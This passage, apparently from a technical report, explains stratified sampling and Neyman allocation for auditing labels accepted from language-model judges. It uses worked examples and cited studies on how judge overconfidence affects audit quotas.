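On Robust 2004, stratifying by grade increased the number of labels Merlo and colleagues needed to estimate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Three strata raised the number from 1,298 to 1,782 for Mistral, from 956 to 1,282 for Llama and from 950 to 1,512 for Qwen. Two strata raised Mistral's number to 3,025. With three strata, Qwen's estimated kappa also averaged 0.13, compared with 0.22 under simple random sampling and a true value of 0.21. The researchers attribute these results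 to uneven strata. The judges marked over 85% of the pairs as irrelevant, which put them all in one stratum, and the kappa estimator requires a fair number of labels from every stratum. On the two Deep Learning collections, however, using one stratum per grade reduced the number of labels needed by up to 20%.

The variance split guarantees that proportional strata will help when estimating an error rate, because an error rate is an average over labels. The guarantee does not extend to kappa, which is not such an average.

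### Combining features

Several features together can separate errors better than any one of them. Mozer and colleagues tested combinations on two sets of school essays that people had already scored. For each essay, GPT-4o mini output a score and a confidence level. The researchers estimated the average human score by correcting the model's average score, using the differences between human and model scores in a sample. Their strata therefore had to separate essays with different scoring errors. They compared about 20 to 25 ways of dividing each set, based on the model's score, its reported confidence, essay length and pairs of these.

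The researchers divided 5,294 essays by first- and second-graders into four strata by machine score. The machine scores were too high throughout, especially at the top. In the control group of the trial that produced the essays, the machine overrated the lowest quarter by 0.46 points on average and the highest-scored essays by 1.75. For 25,996 essays by older students, the researchers crossed four levels of machine score with two of length. In both cases, stratification cut the variance by about a fifth compared with simple random sampling. Part of the reduction for the older students' essays may come from a difference in scale, since the researchers list an average prediction of 5.32 for essays that the model scored 4.

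The researchers had to pick these strata without looking at the human scores, as an owner would. They chose the division whose strata differed most in average machine score. This criterion favours dividing by the machine's score over dividing by its confidence, but it worked reasonably well. When the researchers later ranked the candidate divisions by how well they separated actual scoring errors, the correlations between the two rankings were 0.97 and 0.73.

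If results from earlier audits are available, the owner can use them to fit a regression that predicts each accepted label's chance of error from its confidence, assigned label and task type, and then stratify on that prediction. This follows from the k-means result and avoids a separate stratum for every combination of features. A poor regression makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The owner needs to fix the strata before the new audits begin, because choosing them to fit errors already found in those audits would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

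### The number of strata

Splitting strata further cannot increase the variance within them, but the benefit shrinks quickly as strata are added. Suppose the error rate rises linearly from the most to the least confident label. With *H* equal strata, 1/*H*² of the variation in error rates remains within the strata, which is a quarter with two strata, 4% with five and 1% with ten.

Extra strata have greater drawbacks when audits are few, because the owner needs at least two audits in each stratum to estimate its variance. Liu and colleagues had a budget of 100 human labels for HelpSteer3. When they used ten score bins in each of four task types, 30 of the 40 strata received only two labels each. With Qwen's scores, five bins per type gave a lower mean squared error than ten, probably because the two-label minimum had given small strata more than their proportional share and left fewer labels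 for large ones. Having so few labels per stratum can also make confidence intervals too narrow.

Merlo and colleagues saw the same tendency in one of their simulations. Qwen on Deep Learning 2019 needed 818 labels with five strata and 879 with seven, although these are averages over ten runs and so are noisy. Fogliato and colleagues advise forming as many strata as possible, which is sound when each stratum will still receive plenty of labels. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten score bins, and fewer for small budgets.

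Crossing features uses up the audit budget fastest. Three confidence groups, two assigned labels and ten task types make 60 cells, so a budget of 1,000 audits allows about 17 per cell on average, but the cells are very unequal in size. Suppose 4,000 labels in the example pool concern medical questions, with the same mix of confidence as the rest. Only 200 of them are in the low-confidence group, and proportional allocation gives that cell two audits. Splitting it by assigned label would leave an average of one audit per half. It makes more sense to use fine confidence groups for large task types and merge them for small ones.

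### Strata by task type

Dividing labels by task type helps the overall estimate only if error rates differ between types by several percentage points. It is also useful when someone needs an error rate for each type. For example, the owner might want to set a separate confidence threshold for medical questions, or a team might plan to train a model on the medical labels alone. An overall error rate of 2% would be of little use to that team if the medical rate were 10%.

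After a simple random audit, the owner can calculate the error rate among the medical labels that happened to be in the sample, even if they were not a separate stratum. Making them a stratum lets the owner control how many are audited. The precision of an estimate for one type of label depends on that number, and hardly at all on the type's share of the pool.

Under proportional allocation, the 4,000 medical labels get 40 audits. If their error rate is also 2%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, too large to tell 2% from 5%. Giving them 160 audits halves the standard error to 1.1 points. The other 96,000 labels then get 840 audits instead of 960. If there are no other strata, the standard error of the overall estimate rises only from 0.44 to 0.47 points. Giving extra audits to one small but important type is therefore usually worthwhile.

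Estimating the error rate separately for every task type takes many audits. Dividing 1,000 audits equally among 20 task types gives each type 50, and at a true error rate of 2%, each estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Reducing every standard error to 1 point would take about 3,900 audits. With fewer audits, the owner can group task types that share a threshold or a use, and keep separate strata for those where a different error rate would change a decision.

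## Neyman allocation

Once the strata are fixed, the owner must decide how many labels to audit in each. Kumar and Raj point out that if the labels in each stratum were either all right or all wrong, one audit per stratum would give the exact error rate of the whole pool. The more a stratum mixes right and wrong labels, the more audits it takes to measure its error rate.

Neyman allocation assigns audits to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of errors within it. For a fixed number of audits, this split minimizes the standard error. The rule is named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (Wright, 2014) notes that Alexander Tschuprow had found it more than a decade earlier.

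### Deriving the rule

Write *Sₕ* for the standard deviation of the scores in stratum *h*, so that *Sₕ* = √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)). The error rate found in *nₕ* audits has variance *Sₕ*²/*nₕ*, and it enters the overall estimate with weight *Wₕ*. The estimate therefore has variance

*V* = Σ *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*.

The owner wants to make *V* as small as possible while the *nₕ* add up to *n*. The standard tool for a problem with such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown constant λ that multiplies the constraint:

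*L* = Σ *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ* + λ(Σ *nₕ* − *n*).

Setting the derivative with respect to each *nₕ* to zero gives

*Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*² = λ, or *nₕ* = *WₕSₕ*/√λ.

The left side of the first equation is roughly the variance that one more audit in stratum *h* would remove. At the best split, this amount is the same in every stratum. Otherwise, the owner could lower *V* by moving an audit from a stratum where it removes less variance to one where it removes more. Under proportional allocation in the example pool, one more low-confidence audit removes 32 times as much variance as one more high-confidence audit, so moving some audits from high-confidence to low-confidence labels would lower *V* a lot.

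The value of λ follows from the requirement that the audits add up to *n*. Let *S̄* = Σ *WₕSₕ* be the average standard deviation, weighted by stratum size. Then

*nₕ* = *nWₕSₕ*/*S̄* and *V* = *S̄*²/*n*.

### The square root of the error rate

When errors are rare, 1 − *pₕ* is close to 1, so the standard deviation is close to √*pₕ*. Audit rates therefore differ considerably less between strata than error rates do. In the example pool, low-confidence labels are wrong 40 times as often as high-confidence ones, but their standard deviation is only 5.7 times as large (0.4 against 0.0705), so Neyman allocation audits them at 5.7 times the rate.

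It may seem more natural to put the audits where the errors are. The pool has 400 errors in the high-confidence group, 600 in the middle and 1,000 in the low, so this would mean 200, 300 and 500 audits. But substituting *nₕ* = *nWₕpₕ*/*p* into the variance gives

*V* = (*p*/*n*) Σ *Wₕ*(1 − *pₕ*) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

which is exactly the variance of a simple random audit. The split finds many more errors, 113 on average instead of 20, and estimates the error rate no better. It takes too many audits from the high-confidence group, whose few errors each then carry a weight of 400.

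### The best split of 1,000 audits

For the example pool, the calculation is:

| Judge's confidence | Share of pool | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.0705 | 0.0564 | 533 |
| Middle | 15% | 0.1960 | 0.0294 | 278 |
| Low | 5% | 0.4000 | 0.0200 | 189 |
| All | 100% | | 0.1058 | 1,000 |

The standard error is 0.1058/√1,000, or 0.33 percentage points. The next table compares this with the alternatives. Its last column is the number of audits each design would need to reach the same precision.

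| Design | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (points) | Audits to match Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 533 | 278 | 189 | 0.33 | 1,000 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.37 | 1,190 |
| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.42 | 1,580 |
| Simple random | 800 on average | 150 on average | 50 on average | 0.44 | 1,750 |

The split of 400, 300 and 300 used earlier to illustrate the weights gives a standard error of 0.35 points, so it was a fairly good choice.

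Under the formula for *nₕ*, a stratum gets more than its proportional share of audits if its standard deviation exceeds the average *S̄*. In this pool *S̄* is 0.106, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.1%. The pool's overall error rate is well above that, at 2%, because the low-confidence group raises the average error rate more than it raises the average standard deviation. A stratum with an error rate between about 1.1% and 2% therefore gets extra audits even though its error rate is below average.

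The high-confidence group has an error rate of only 0.5%, so it gets 533 audits, which is more than half of the total but only two thirds of its proportional share. If its error rate were 1%, the best number would be about 617. So when the aim is a precise estimate of the overall error rate, it is a mistake either to give these labels very few audits because the judge was sure of them or to audit them in full proportion to their number.

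This allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall error rate. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter, warns that an allocation that is best for one quantity may be far from best for another. Moving from proportional to Neyman allocation raises the standard error of the high-confidence group's estimated error rate from 0.25 to 0.31 points, and the expert finds on average 2.7 confidently wrong labels instead of 4.

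### The cost of a wrong split

Neyman proved the rule without a Lagrange multiplier. As Wright shows, he rewrote the variance as a sum of three terms, only one of which depends on the allocation. That term is a sum of squares, and it is zero when the audits follow the rule. His version also gives the price of missing the optimum. If *aₕ* is the share of the audits that stratum *h* gets and *aₕ\** is its share under Neyman allocation, the variance exceeds the minimum by the fraction

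Σ (*aₕ* − *aₕ\**)²/*aₕ*.

Small departures from the optimal allocation barely increase the variance, because the increase depends on squared differences. The 400, 300 and 300 split raises the variance by 9%, although it gives the high-confidence group a quarter fewer audits than the optimum. Large departures matter most in a stratum that gets too few audits, because *aₕ* is in the denominator. Giving the high-confidence group 100 audits and the other two 450 each would triple the variance. The standard error would then be 0.59 points, which is larger than that of a simple random sample.

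This matters in practice because nobody knows the standard deviations before the audit. The owner has to guess them from the judge's confidence or estimate them from a pilot, a small first round of audits.

### When Neyman allocation beats proportional allocation

The variance within the strata splits further, which divides the pool's total variance into three parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = *S̄*² + Σ *Wₕ*(*Sₕ* − *S̄*)² + Σ *Wₕ*(*pₕ* − *p*)².

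For the example pool, this is 0.0196 = 0.0112 + 0.0065 + 0.0019. Proportional allocation removes the last part, the variance between strata. Neyman allocation also removes the middle part, which depends on differences between the strata's standard deviations. Neither part can be negative, so with the correct standard deviations, Neyman allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is at least as precise as simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues state this ordering as the first result of their framework.

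*Stratification* describes Neyman allocation's usual gain over proportional allocation as slight and gives this as the reason practitioners tend to keep the simpler rule. For yes-or-no scores, the gain is often small because the standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), varies only from 0.4 to 0.5 between error rates of 20% and 80%, so strata in that range should be audited at nearly the same rate. Accepted labels fall between 0% and 20%, where the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.4. In the example pool, Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 37% compared with proportional allocation.

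The gain can vary widely on data from real judges. Liu and colleagues used their complete human labels to calculate the best whole-number split across ten score bins, or ten per task type where a dataset had several. Compared with proportional allocation, this split would have reduced mean squared error by 1% to 3% in six comparisons on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% and 11% on HelpSteer3. Across the 19 question-answering systems in AttributedQA, the reduction ranged from 8% to 69%. For one system, the human verdicts in the five lowest-scoring bins were identical, so proportional allocation put half of the labels in bins where they could not reduce the sampling error. These figures are upper limits because finding the best split requires the complete labels. They again concern human verdicts rather than a judge's errors.

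### Equal allocation on MMLU-Pro

Choi and colleagues compared equal, proportional and Neyman allocation in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. They divided the answers into five confidence ranges of equal width and merged neighbouring ranges until each stratum had at least 25 answers. They calculated an ideal Neyman allocation from the true standard deviations. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for Neyman.

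The formula for simple random sampling gives an error of 2.8 points, so equal allocation did much worse than a simple random audit would have. It did worse because the model gave most of its answers similar confidence, which put nearly all of them in one or two strata. If one of five strata holds 90% of the answers, equal allocation takes four fifths of the labels from the remaining tenth, and the estimate is hardly better than one from 40 labels. The reported errors allow a rough check. Equal allocation can multiply the variance of proportional allocation by at most the number of strata times the largest stratum's share. Here the factor was 3.4, so if there were no more than five strata, the largest must have held about two thirds of the answers or more.

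The example pool is just as lopsided, with 80% of its labels in one stratum, but equal allocation comes second there because the large stratum has a different error rate. Equal allocation is optimal when size times standard deviation is the same for every stratum. In the pool, the largest stratum has by far the smallest standard deviation, which partly offsets its size: the sizes are in the ratio 80 to 15 to 5, but the products are in the ratio 53 to 28 to 19. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 19.5% of the questions, so a stratum with most of its answers probably had a substantial error rate too. At 15%, for instance, its standard deviation would be 0.36. No stratum's standard deviation can exceed 0.5, so Neyman allocation would audit the other strata at no more than 1.4 times the large stratum's rate, and the allocation would depend almost entirely on size.

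This also explains why Neyman allocation reduced variance by only about 4% relative to proportional allocation in the experiment. The simulation covered all of the model's answers, including those a pipeline would have sent to people. For a pool of accepted labels with rare errors, the gain should usually be larger and equal allocation less harmful, but both depend on how strongly confidence separates the strata. An owner who doubts that confidence separates them well should prefer proportional allocation, which is safe even when the strata are uninformative.

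### Proportional allocation as the cautious choice

Proportional allocation is itself optimal under a different criterion. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of scores between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value, whatever the true error rates are. For the stratified estimate, Choi and colleagues write it as

Pr(|p̂ − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²/Σ(*Wₕ*²/*nₕ*)).

The left side is the probability that the estimate misses by ε or more. The right side contains the stratum sizes and the numbers of audits but no standard deviations. Minimising it means minimising Σ *Wₕ*²/*nₕ*. This is the earlier problem with every *Sₕ* set to 1, so the solution is proportional allocation, *nₕ* = *nWₕ*.

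For 1,000 audits of the example pool, the inequality guarantees with at least 95% probability that the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true error rate under proportional allocation, 4.9 under Neyman allocation and 6.1 under equal allocation. All three margins are more than twice that error rate. They are wide because the inequality must hold even if half of the labels in every stratum are wrong. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, large estimation errors were rarer than the inequality allows.

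The guarantee is therefore of little direct use for rare errors, but it clarifies the owner's choice between proportional allocation, which protects against the worst case when nothing is known about the strata, and Neyman allocation, which relies on some knowledge of where errors are common.

### Audits that differ in cost

Some audits take longer than others. Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, gives the version of the rule for this case. Let *cₕ* be the cost of one audit in stratum *h* and *C* the total budget. The constraint becomes Σ *cₕnₕ* = *C*, the condition from the Lagrange multiplier becomes *Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/*nₕ*² = λ*cₕ*, and the solution is

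*nₕ* = *C*(*WₕSₕ*/√*cₕ*)/Σ *WₕSₕ*√*cₕ*.

When the cost per audit differs between strata, the number of audits in each stratum is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of its cost per audit. If an audit costs four times as much in one stratum as in the others, that stratum gets half as many audits relative to the others as it would at equal cost, but it takes a larger share of the budget.

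Low-confidence labels probably take longer to audit. Suppose an expert has 5,000 minutes in total and needs 20 minutes for each low-confidence label in the example pool and 5 minutes for any other. Adjusting the allocation for audit time gives 448, 234 and 79 audits, with a standard error of 0.40 points. Keeping the original Neyman proportions would allow about 340, 177 and 121 audits in the same time, with a standard error of 0.42 points. Ignoring even a fourfold difference in audit time raises the standard error only modestly, so rough estimates of audit time are good enough.

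### Whole numbers and minimum counts

The formulas rarely give whole numbers. In the example pool, rounding to the nearest audit makes no important difference, but rounding matters more when there are many strata or few audits. Rounding every number up could add nearly one audit per stratum, and Wright mentions a US Census Bureau survey with 391 strata. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also exceed the budget. In Wright's example with unequal costs and a 55-dollar budget, the formula gives 4.36, 3.91 and 3.74 units, and rounding these to 4, 4 and 4 raises the cost to 56 dollars.

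For equal costs, Wright gives an exact method that needs no rounding. It starts with one audit in each stratum and hands out the rest one at a time. Raising a stratum from *m* audits to *m* + 1 lowers the variance by

*Wₕ*²*Sₕ*²/(*m*(*m* + 1)),

and each new audit goes to the stratum where this reduction is largest. Always taking the best next step doesn't solve every optimization problem, but it does solve this one, because the reductions within a stratum only get smaller. In an example with 149 units and a sample of 10, the usual rounding gives 5, 4 and 1 units, while the exact method gives 4, 4 and 2 and a variance 2.5% lower. Choi and colleagues assigned the audits in their simulations in the same way. Wright (2012), in *The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions*, points out that the United States solves an identical problem after each census, when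 it divides the 435 seats of the House of Representatives among the states.

The formula can also assign a stratum more audits than it has labels, as Wright (2017) warns in *Exact optimal sample allocation*. With a budget of 30,000 audits, the low-confidence group in the example pool would get 5,670, although it contains only 5,000 labels. The remedy is to audit the whole stratum and reapply the formula to divide the remaining audits among the other strata. *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) calls this procedure recursive Neyman allocation.

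Minimum counts are more important for accepted labels. If the owner assumes a stratum contains no errors, its standard deviation is zero and the formula gives it no audits, so the weighted estimate would no longer be unbiased. Every stratum therefore needs at least one audit, or two if the owner wants to estimate its variance. Wright's method easily handles such limits by starting from the minimum counts instead of from one and skipping any stratum that has reached its maximum.

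Two audits are still far too few where errors are rare. In the high-confidence group, both audited labels would be correct 99% of the time, and the estimated variance would then be zero. A higher minimum adds little to the overall standard error when the stratum is small. Suppose 500 of the high-confidence labels come from a new type of task, and the owner puts them in a separate stratum. If the owner assumes they have the same 0.5% error rate as the rest, Neyman allocation gives them about 3 of the 1,000 audits. Raising this to 20 increases the overall standard error by less than 1%, and if the judge is wrong on 15% of the new tasks, the 20 audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

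## When the judge's confidence sets the allocation

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of errors in each stratum, which the owner doesn't know before the audit but can guess from the judge's confidence without checking any labels. A confidence of 0.95 implies a 5% chance that the label is wrong, so a stratum full of such labels should have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22. Score-based allocation uses these guesses in Neyman's formula. It can avoid many label checks when the scores roughly indicate where errors are common, but with an overconfident judge it can be less precise than a simple random audit.

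### Quotas from scores

Let *uᵢ* be the chance of error that the judge's score implies for label *i*, which is one minus its confidence. If these chances were correct, the expected variance in a large stratum would be the average of *uᵢ*(1 − *uᵢ*), for the uncertainty about each label, plus the variance of *uᵢ*, for the differences between labels. Write *ūₕ* for the average of *uᵢ* in stratum *h*. The first part equals *ūₕ* minus the average of *uᵢ*², and the second equals the average of *uᵢ*² minus *ūₕ*², so they add up to *ūₕ*(1 − *ūₕ*). The quota, meaning the number of audits assigned to the stratum, is then

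*nₕ* = *nWₕ*√(*ūₕ*(1 − *ūₕ*)) / Σ *Wₖ*√(*ūₖ*(1 − *ūₖ*)),

where the sum runs over all strata *k*. The owner can calculate it from the judge's scores before any expert starts work.

Later work on language-model judges builds on the score-based allocation in StratPPI. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* to estimate average human ratings. They tested it on multilingual summaries, answers with cited evidence and photographs of galaxies, using ten strata for each dataset. The scores came from models trained to classify such items. Score-based quotas gave narrower confidence intervals than proportional allocation on all three datasets. The gain was largest for the galaxies, at about 10 percentage points of interval width relative to using human labels alone.

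The method did less well with a language model as the judge. To compare two chatbots, Fisch and colleagues asked Gemini Ultra for ten verdicts on each pair of answers and used the average as its confidence. Score-based quotas helped when there were few human labels, but with more labels the rule became "overly aggressive", which the researchers attribute to poor calibration. When all ten verdicts name the same winner, the score is exactly 0 or 1, and the formula treats the outcome as certain.

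### Ranking labels and setting quotas

An owner can use confidence to sort labels into strata, to set the quotas, or both. Sorting still works if the judge is overconfident, because it uses only the order of the scores. Quotas depend on the size of the scores, most sensitively near the top of the range. For small *ūₕ* the implied standard deviation is about √*ūₕ*, so raising a stratum's average confidence from 99% to 99.9%, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, cuts its audit rate relative to the other strata by a factor of about 3.2. Few judges' scores can distinguish between such values.

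The judge need not be fully calibrated for the quotas to work, however. If it understates every stratum's error rate by the same factor, the implied standard deviations shrink by almost the same factor as each other and the quotas hardly change. Suppose the scores in the example pool implied error rates of 0.1%, 0.8% and 4%, each a fifth of the true rate. The quotas would be 522, 276 and 202, close to the ideal 533, 278 and 189. Overconfidence is harmful when the factor differs between strata, particularly when it is largest among the labels with the highest scores. The factor differs even if the gap in percentage points is the same everywhere. If accuracy were 10 points below confidence in every stratum, an implied error rate of 20% would really be 30%, but an implied 0.1% would really be 10.1%.

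Liu and colleagues found that the better judge for forming score bins was not always the better one for setting quotas. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, two of their three datasets of human preferences, bins based on Qwen's scores reduced the error of the estimate more than bins based on Mistral's. But using Qwen's scores to set quotas raised the mean squared error by 3% to 4% compared with proportional allocation over the same bins, while using Mistral's left it almost unchanged. On these two datasets, Qwen ranked the items better but was worse at predicting how much the human verdicts would vary. On HelpSteer3, the third dataset, Qwen's scores were better for both uses.

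### An overconfident judge in the example pool

Suppose the judge's scores imply an error rate of 0.1% in the high-confidence group, but the actual rate is 3%. In the other two groups, the scores correctly imply error rates of 4% and 20%. The pool then contains 4,000 errors, or 4% of its labels, and 2,400 of those errors are in the high-confidence group.

The implied standard deviation in the high-confidence group is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.032, although the real one is 0.171. The formula assigns about 339, 393 and 268 audits to the high, middle and low groups. The true standard deviations would give 734, 158 and 108. With the score-based quotas, the variance of the estimate is

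0.8² × 0.0291/339 + 0.15² × 0.0384/393 + 0.05² × 0.16/268 ≈ 0.0000586,

and the standard error is 0.77 percentage points. A simple random audit would have a standard error of 0.62 points, proportional allocation 0.61 and the best possible split 0.59. The owner would need about 1,530 audits under the score-based quotas to match 1,000 simple random ones. The high-confidence group accounts for 94% of the variance, because each error found there carries a weight of 236.

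The estimate is still unbiased, because the scores fixed the inclusion probabilities before the draw. Only the precision suffers.

The damage grows quickly as the score approaches 100%. In the next table, the judge's true accuracy in the high-confidence group is always 97%, and only the accuracy implied by its scores changes:

| Implied accuracy, high group | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (points) |
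|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (correct) | 734 | 158 | 108 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 617 | 228 | 155 | 0.60 |
| 99.5% | 533 | 278 | 189 | 0.63 |
| 99.9% | 339 | 393 | 268 | 0.77 |
| 99.99% | 139 | 512 | 349 | 1.17 |

Understating the error rate by a factor of three barely worsens the estimate. At a factor of six, the estimate is slightly worse than one from a simple random audit. Even perfect scores would help little in this pool, because the high-confidence group is no longer much more reliable than the middle one and proportional allocation is close to optimal.

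An owner who trusts the scores will also expect far too much precision. If the implied error rates were true, the standard error would be 0.24 points, less than a third of its real size. The owner would discover the mistake only after spending the audit budget, when the expert had found about 10 errors among the 339 high-confidence labels instead of the 0.3 implied by the scores.

### Score-based quotas on 19 question-answering systems

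Liu and colleagues tested score-based quotas on the 19 systems in AttributedQA, using the AutoAIS scores. For each system, they spread 250 human labels over ten score bins, with at least two labels per bin. They changed only the quotas and compared the results with those from proportional allocation.

The mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and rose for six, by up to 71.7%. The largest reduction was for RTR-2, the system with identical human verdicts in its five lowest bins. AutoAIS gave those answers low scores, so the formula correctly moved labels to other bins.

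The largest increase was for Post + reranking. AutoAIS gave the answers in this system's top bin scores of almost 1, which implied that nearly all of them had good evidence, but human raters found that only 77% did. The bin's standard deviation was therefore about 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5, yet the formula cut the number of labels from 25 of its 100 answers to 5. This raised the bin's contribution to the variance about sixfold. The total variance rose by less because the 20 labels moved to other bins made the estimates there more precise.

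The other system with a reranking step had the second-largest increase, 51%, and none of the remaining systems had an increase above 10%. If reranking favoured answers an automatic checker scores highly, these increases would fit a warning by Fisch and colleagues that automatic raters can become much less reliable when developers optimize systems against them. The same problem could affect accepted labels if a company uses them to train models that its judge then rates.

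The effects were much smaller on the preference datasets. Score-based quotas reduced the error on HelpSteer3 by 3% with Mistral's scores and 7% with Qwen's. The best possible split would have reduced it by 11% with Qwen's scores. The 7% gain fell to under 3% when the researchers labelled a twentieth of the items instead of a quarter.

Score-based quotas lowered the error for most systems, but they were less reliable than proportional quotas for picking the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional quotas identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of simulated evaluations, compared with 97.2% for score-based quotas. With 100 labels per system, the figures were 89.9% and 85.8%. An owner who audits several judges to choose one should therefore test how often an allocation identifies the best judge, as well as how precisely it estimates each judge's error rate.

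Fogliato and colleagues had already seen the same failure with image classifiers. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects, score-based Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to the stratum where predicted accuracy was close to 1 but actual correctness varied considerably. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the classifier made few errors in the high-score range, as its scores predicted. Proportional allocation assigned too many labels there, and score-based allocation brought a large gain. Across the benchmark, score-based allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling.

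In both studies, the method failed when it shifted labels away from high-scoring items whose correctness varied more than the scores implied. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, because a judge can be right about most items and still be wrong about which strata contain its errors.

### Sharpening and softening the scores

Liu and colleagues also changed the scores directly to see how overconfidence affects the quotas. They raised each predicted probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the scores, turning 0.8 into 0.94, and a temperature of 2 softens them, turning 0.8 into 0.67. The strata, human labels and budget stayed the same, so only the quotas could change the result.

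Sharpening increased the mean squared error in 26 of 27 comparisons (19 question-answering systems and eight comparisons on preference data). Softening reduced it in 20. Some of that improvement may have come from better calibration, which also improved in 20 comparisons. But softening also makes the implied standard deviations more alike, which moved the quotas closer to proportional allocation in 25 comparisons. In one of the preference comparisons, softening reduced the error even though it made calibration worse. The experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

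In the example pool, applying a temperature of 2 makes calibration worse but improves the quotas. With two possible outcomes, this temperature replaces the odds with their square root. The high-confidence group's score of 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, which become about 32 to 1, or 96.9%, which is almost exactly right. For the other two groups, the implied error rates rise from a correct 4% and 20% to 17% and 33%. The average gap between implied and true error rates, weighted by group size, grows from 2.3 to 2.7 points. Yet the quotas become about 633, 258 and 108, and the standard error falls from 0.77 to 0.60 points.

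Softening also raises the standard error only slightly when the scores are already accurate. In the original pool, where 0.5% of the high-confidence labels are wrong, the standard error is 0.33 points with accurate scores, 0.37 with softened scores, and 0.42 with proportional allocation. Overconfidence moves the quotas away from proportional allocation and past the optimum, while moderate underconfidence leaves them between proportional allocation and the optimum.

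### How overconfident current judges are

Current models differ widely in calibration. On the questions with images, Choi and colleagues found average overconfidence of 10 to 60 points, and the models' accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%. On the text questions of MMLU-Pro, answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated there, but several other models were strongly overconfident. The confidence scores were therefore informative enough to form strata, but too inaccurate to set quotas without a check.

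In those tests, the models rated their own answers. The researchers also had models mark each other's answers as right or wrong, which is a different task. Most accepted the great majority of correct answers, but several also accepted many incorrect ones. On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. These figures describe its verdicts, not its confidence, but they suggest that a pool of accepted labels could contain many errors.

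Studies of judges also report overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. They proposed combining several models into one judge, which improved calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known problem and compares four ways of measuring a judge's uncertainty. As a remedy, it proposes a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is right. Training a probe requires access to those activations, which companies that sell models through an API rarely give.

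Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked judges to state the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarization. They evaluated these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. Their eight main judges averaged 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.88 depending on the judge and task. These judges were small open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger judges should do better.

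Most of this evidence covers all of a model's verdicts or averages over a wide range of confidence. Score-based allocation depends on how the accuracy of labels scored at 99% or higher compares with that of the other accepted labels. An average gap doesn't show this, so the owner needs audits of the judge's own accepted labels.

### Recalibrating on past audits

If the owner has audited earlier labels from the same judge, the simplest correction is to replace the implied error rate in each stratum with the rate the experts found. Another is to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into observed accuracy. A curve that always rises keeps the labels in the same order, as Afrin and Shihab note. Strata based on rank then stay the same, and only the quotas change.

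When Fogliato and colleagues recalibrated scores from a larger model, Neyman allocation consistently matched or beat simple random sampling. However, they fitted the recalibration curve to labels for a random half of each dataset, which is far more labels than most owners have. The recalibration and evaluation halves also came from the same collection, so the relation between score and accuracy was the same in both.

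A curve fitted to one kind of task can fail on another. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers from one task to another, and a standard two-parameter curve did harm in 34% of them. Adjusting only the temperature, using 16 labels from the new task, reduced this to 9%. The methods differ in flexibility as well as in the source of their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of labels from the new task. The result also may not carry over to accepted labels, where errors are rare. If 97% of accepted labels are correct, a sample of 16 has only a 39% chance of containing an error.

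Unlabelled items from the new task can't replace audits. Afrin and Shihab proved that, without assumptions about how the tasks are related, no method that uses old labels and new unlabelled items can guarantee calibrated scores, because two tasks can have identical items and scores but different correct answers. If only the mix of items has changed, and the judge is as accurate as before on each kind of item, the owner can reweight the old audits to match the new mix. This assumption fails if an update changes the judge or if new instructions change which labels count as correct.

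Outdated audits can produce the same bad quotas as overconfident scores. Suppose last year's audit correctly found an error rate of 0.5% among high-confidence labels, and the rate has since risen to 3%. Neyman allocation with the old rate gives 533, 278 and 189 audits and a standard error of 0.63 points, the same as the table's row for an implied accuracy of 99.5%.

Past audits don't have to be very precise to be useful, though. The quotas depend on the square root of the error rate, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two changes a stratum's audit rate, relative to the others, by a factor of about 1.4. Gross overconfidence is easy to spot. In 200 randomly audited labels with an implied accuracy of 99.9%, the expert should find about 0.2 errors on average, but would find six if the true error rate were 3%.

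### Limits on the quotas

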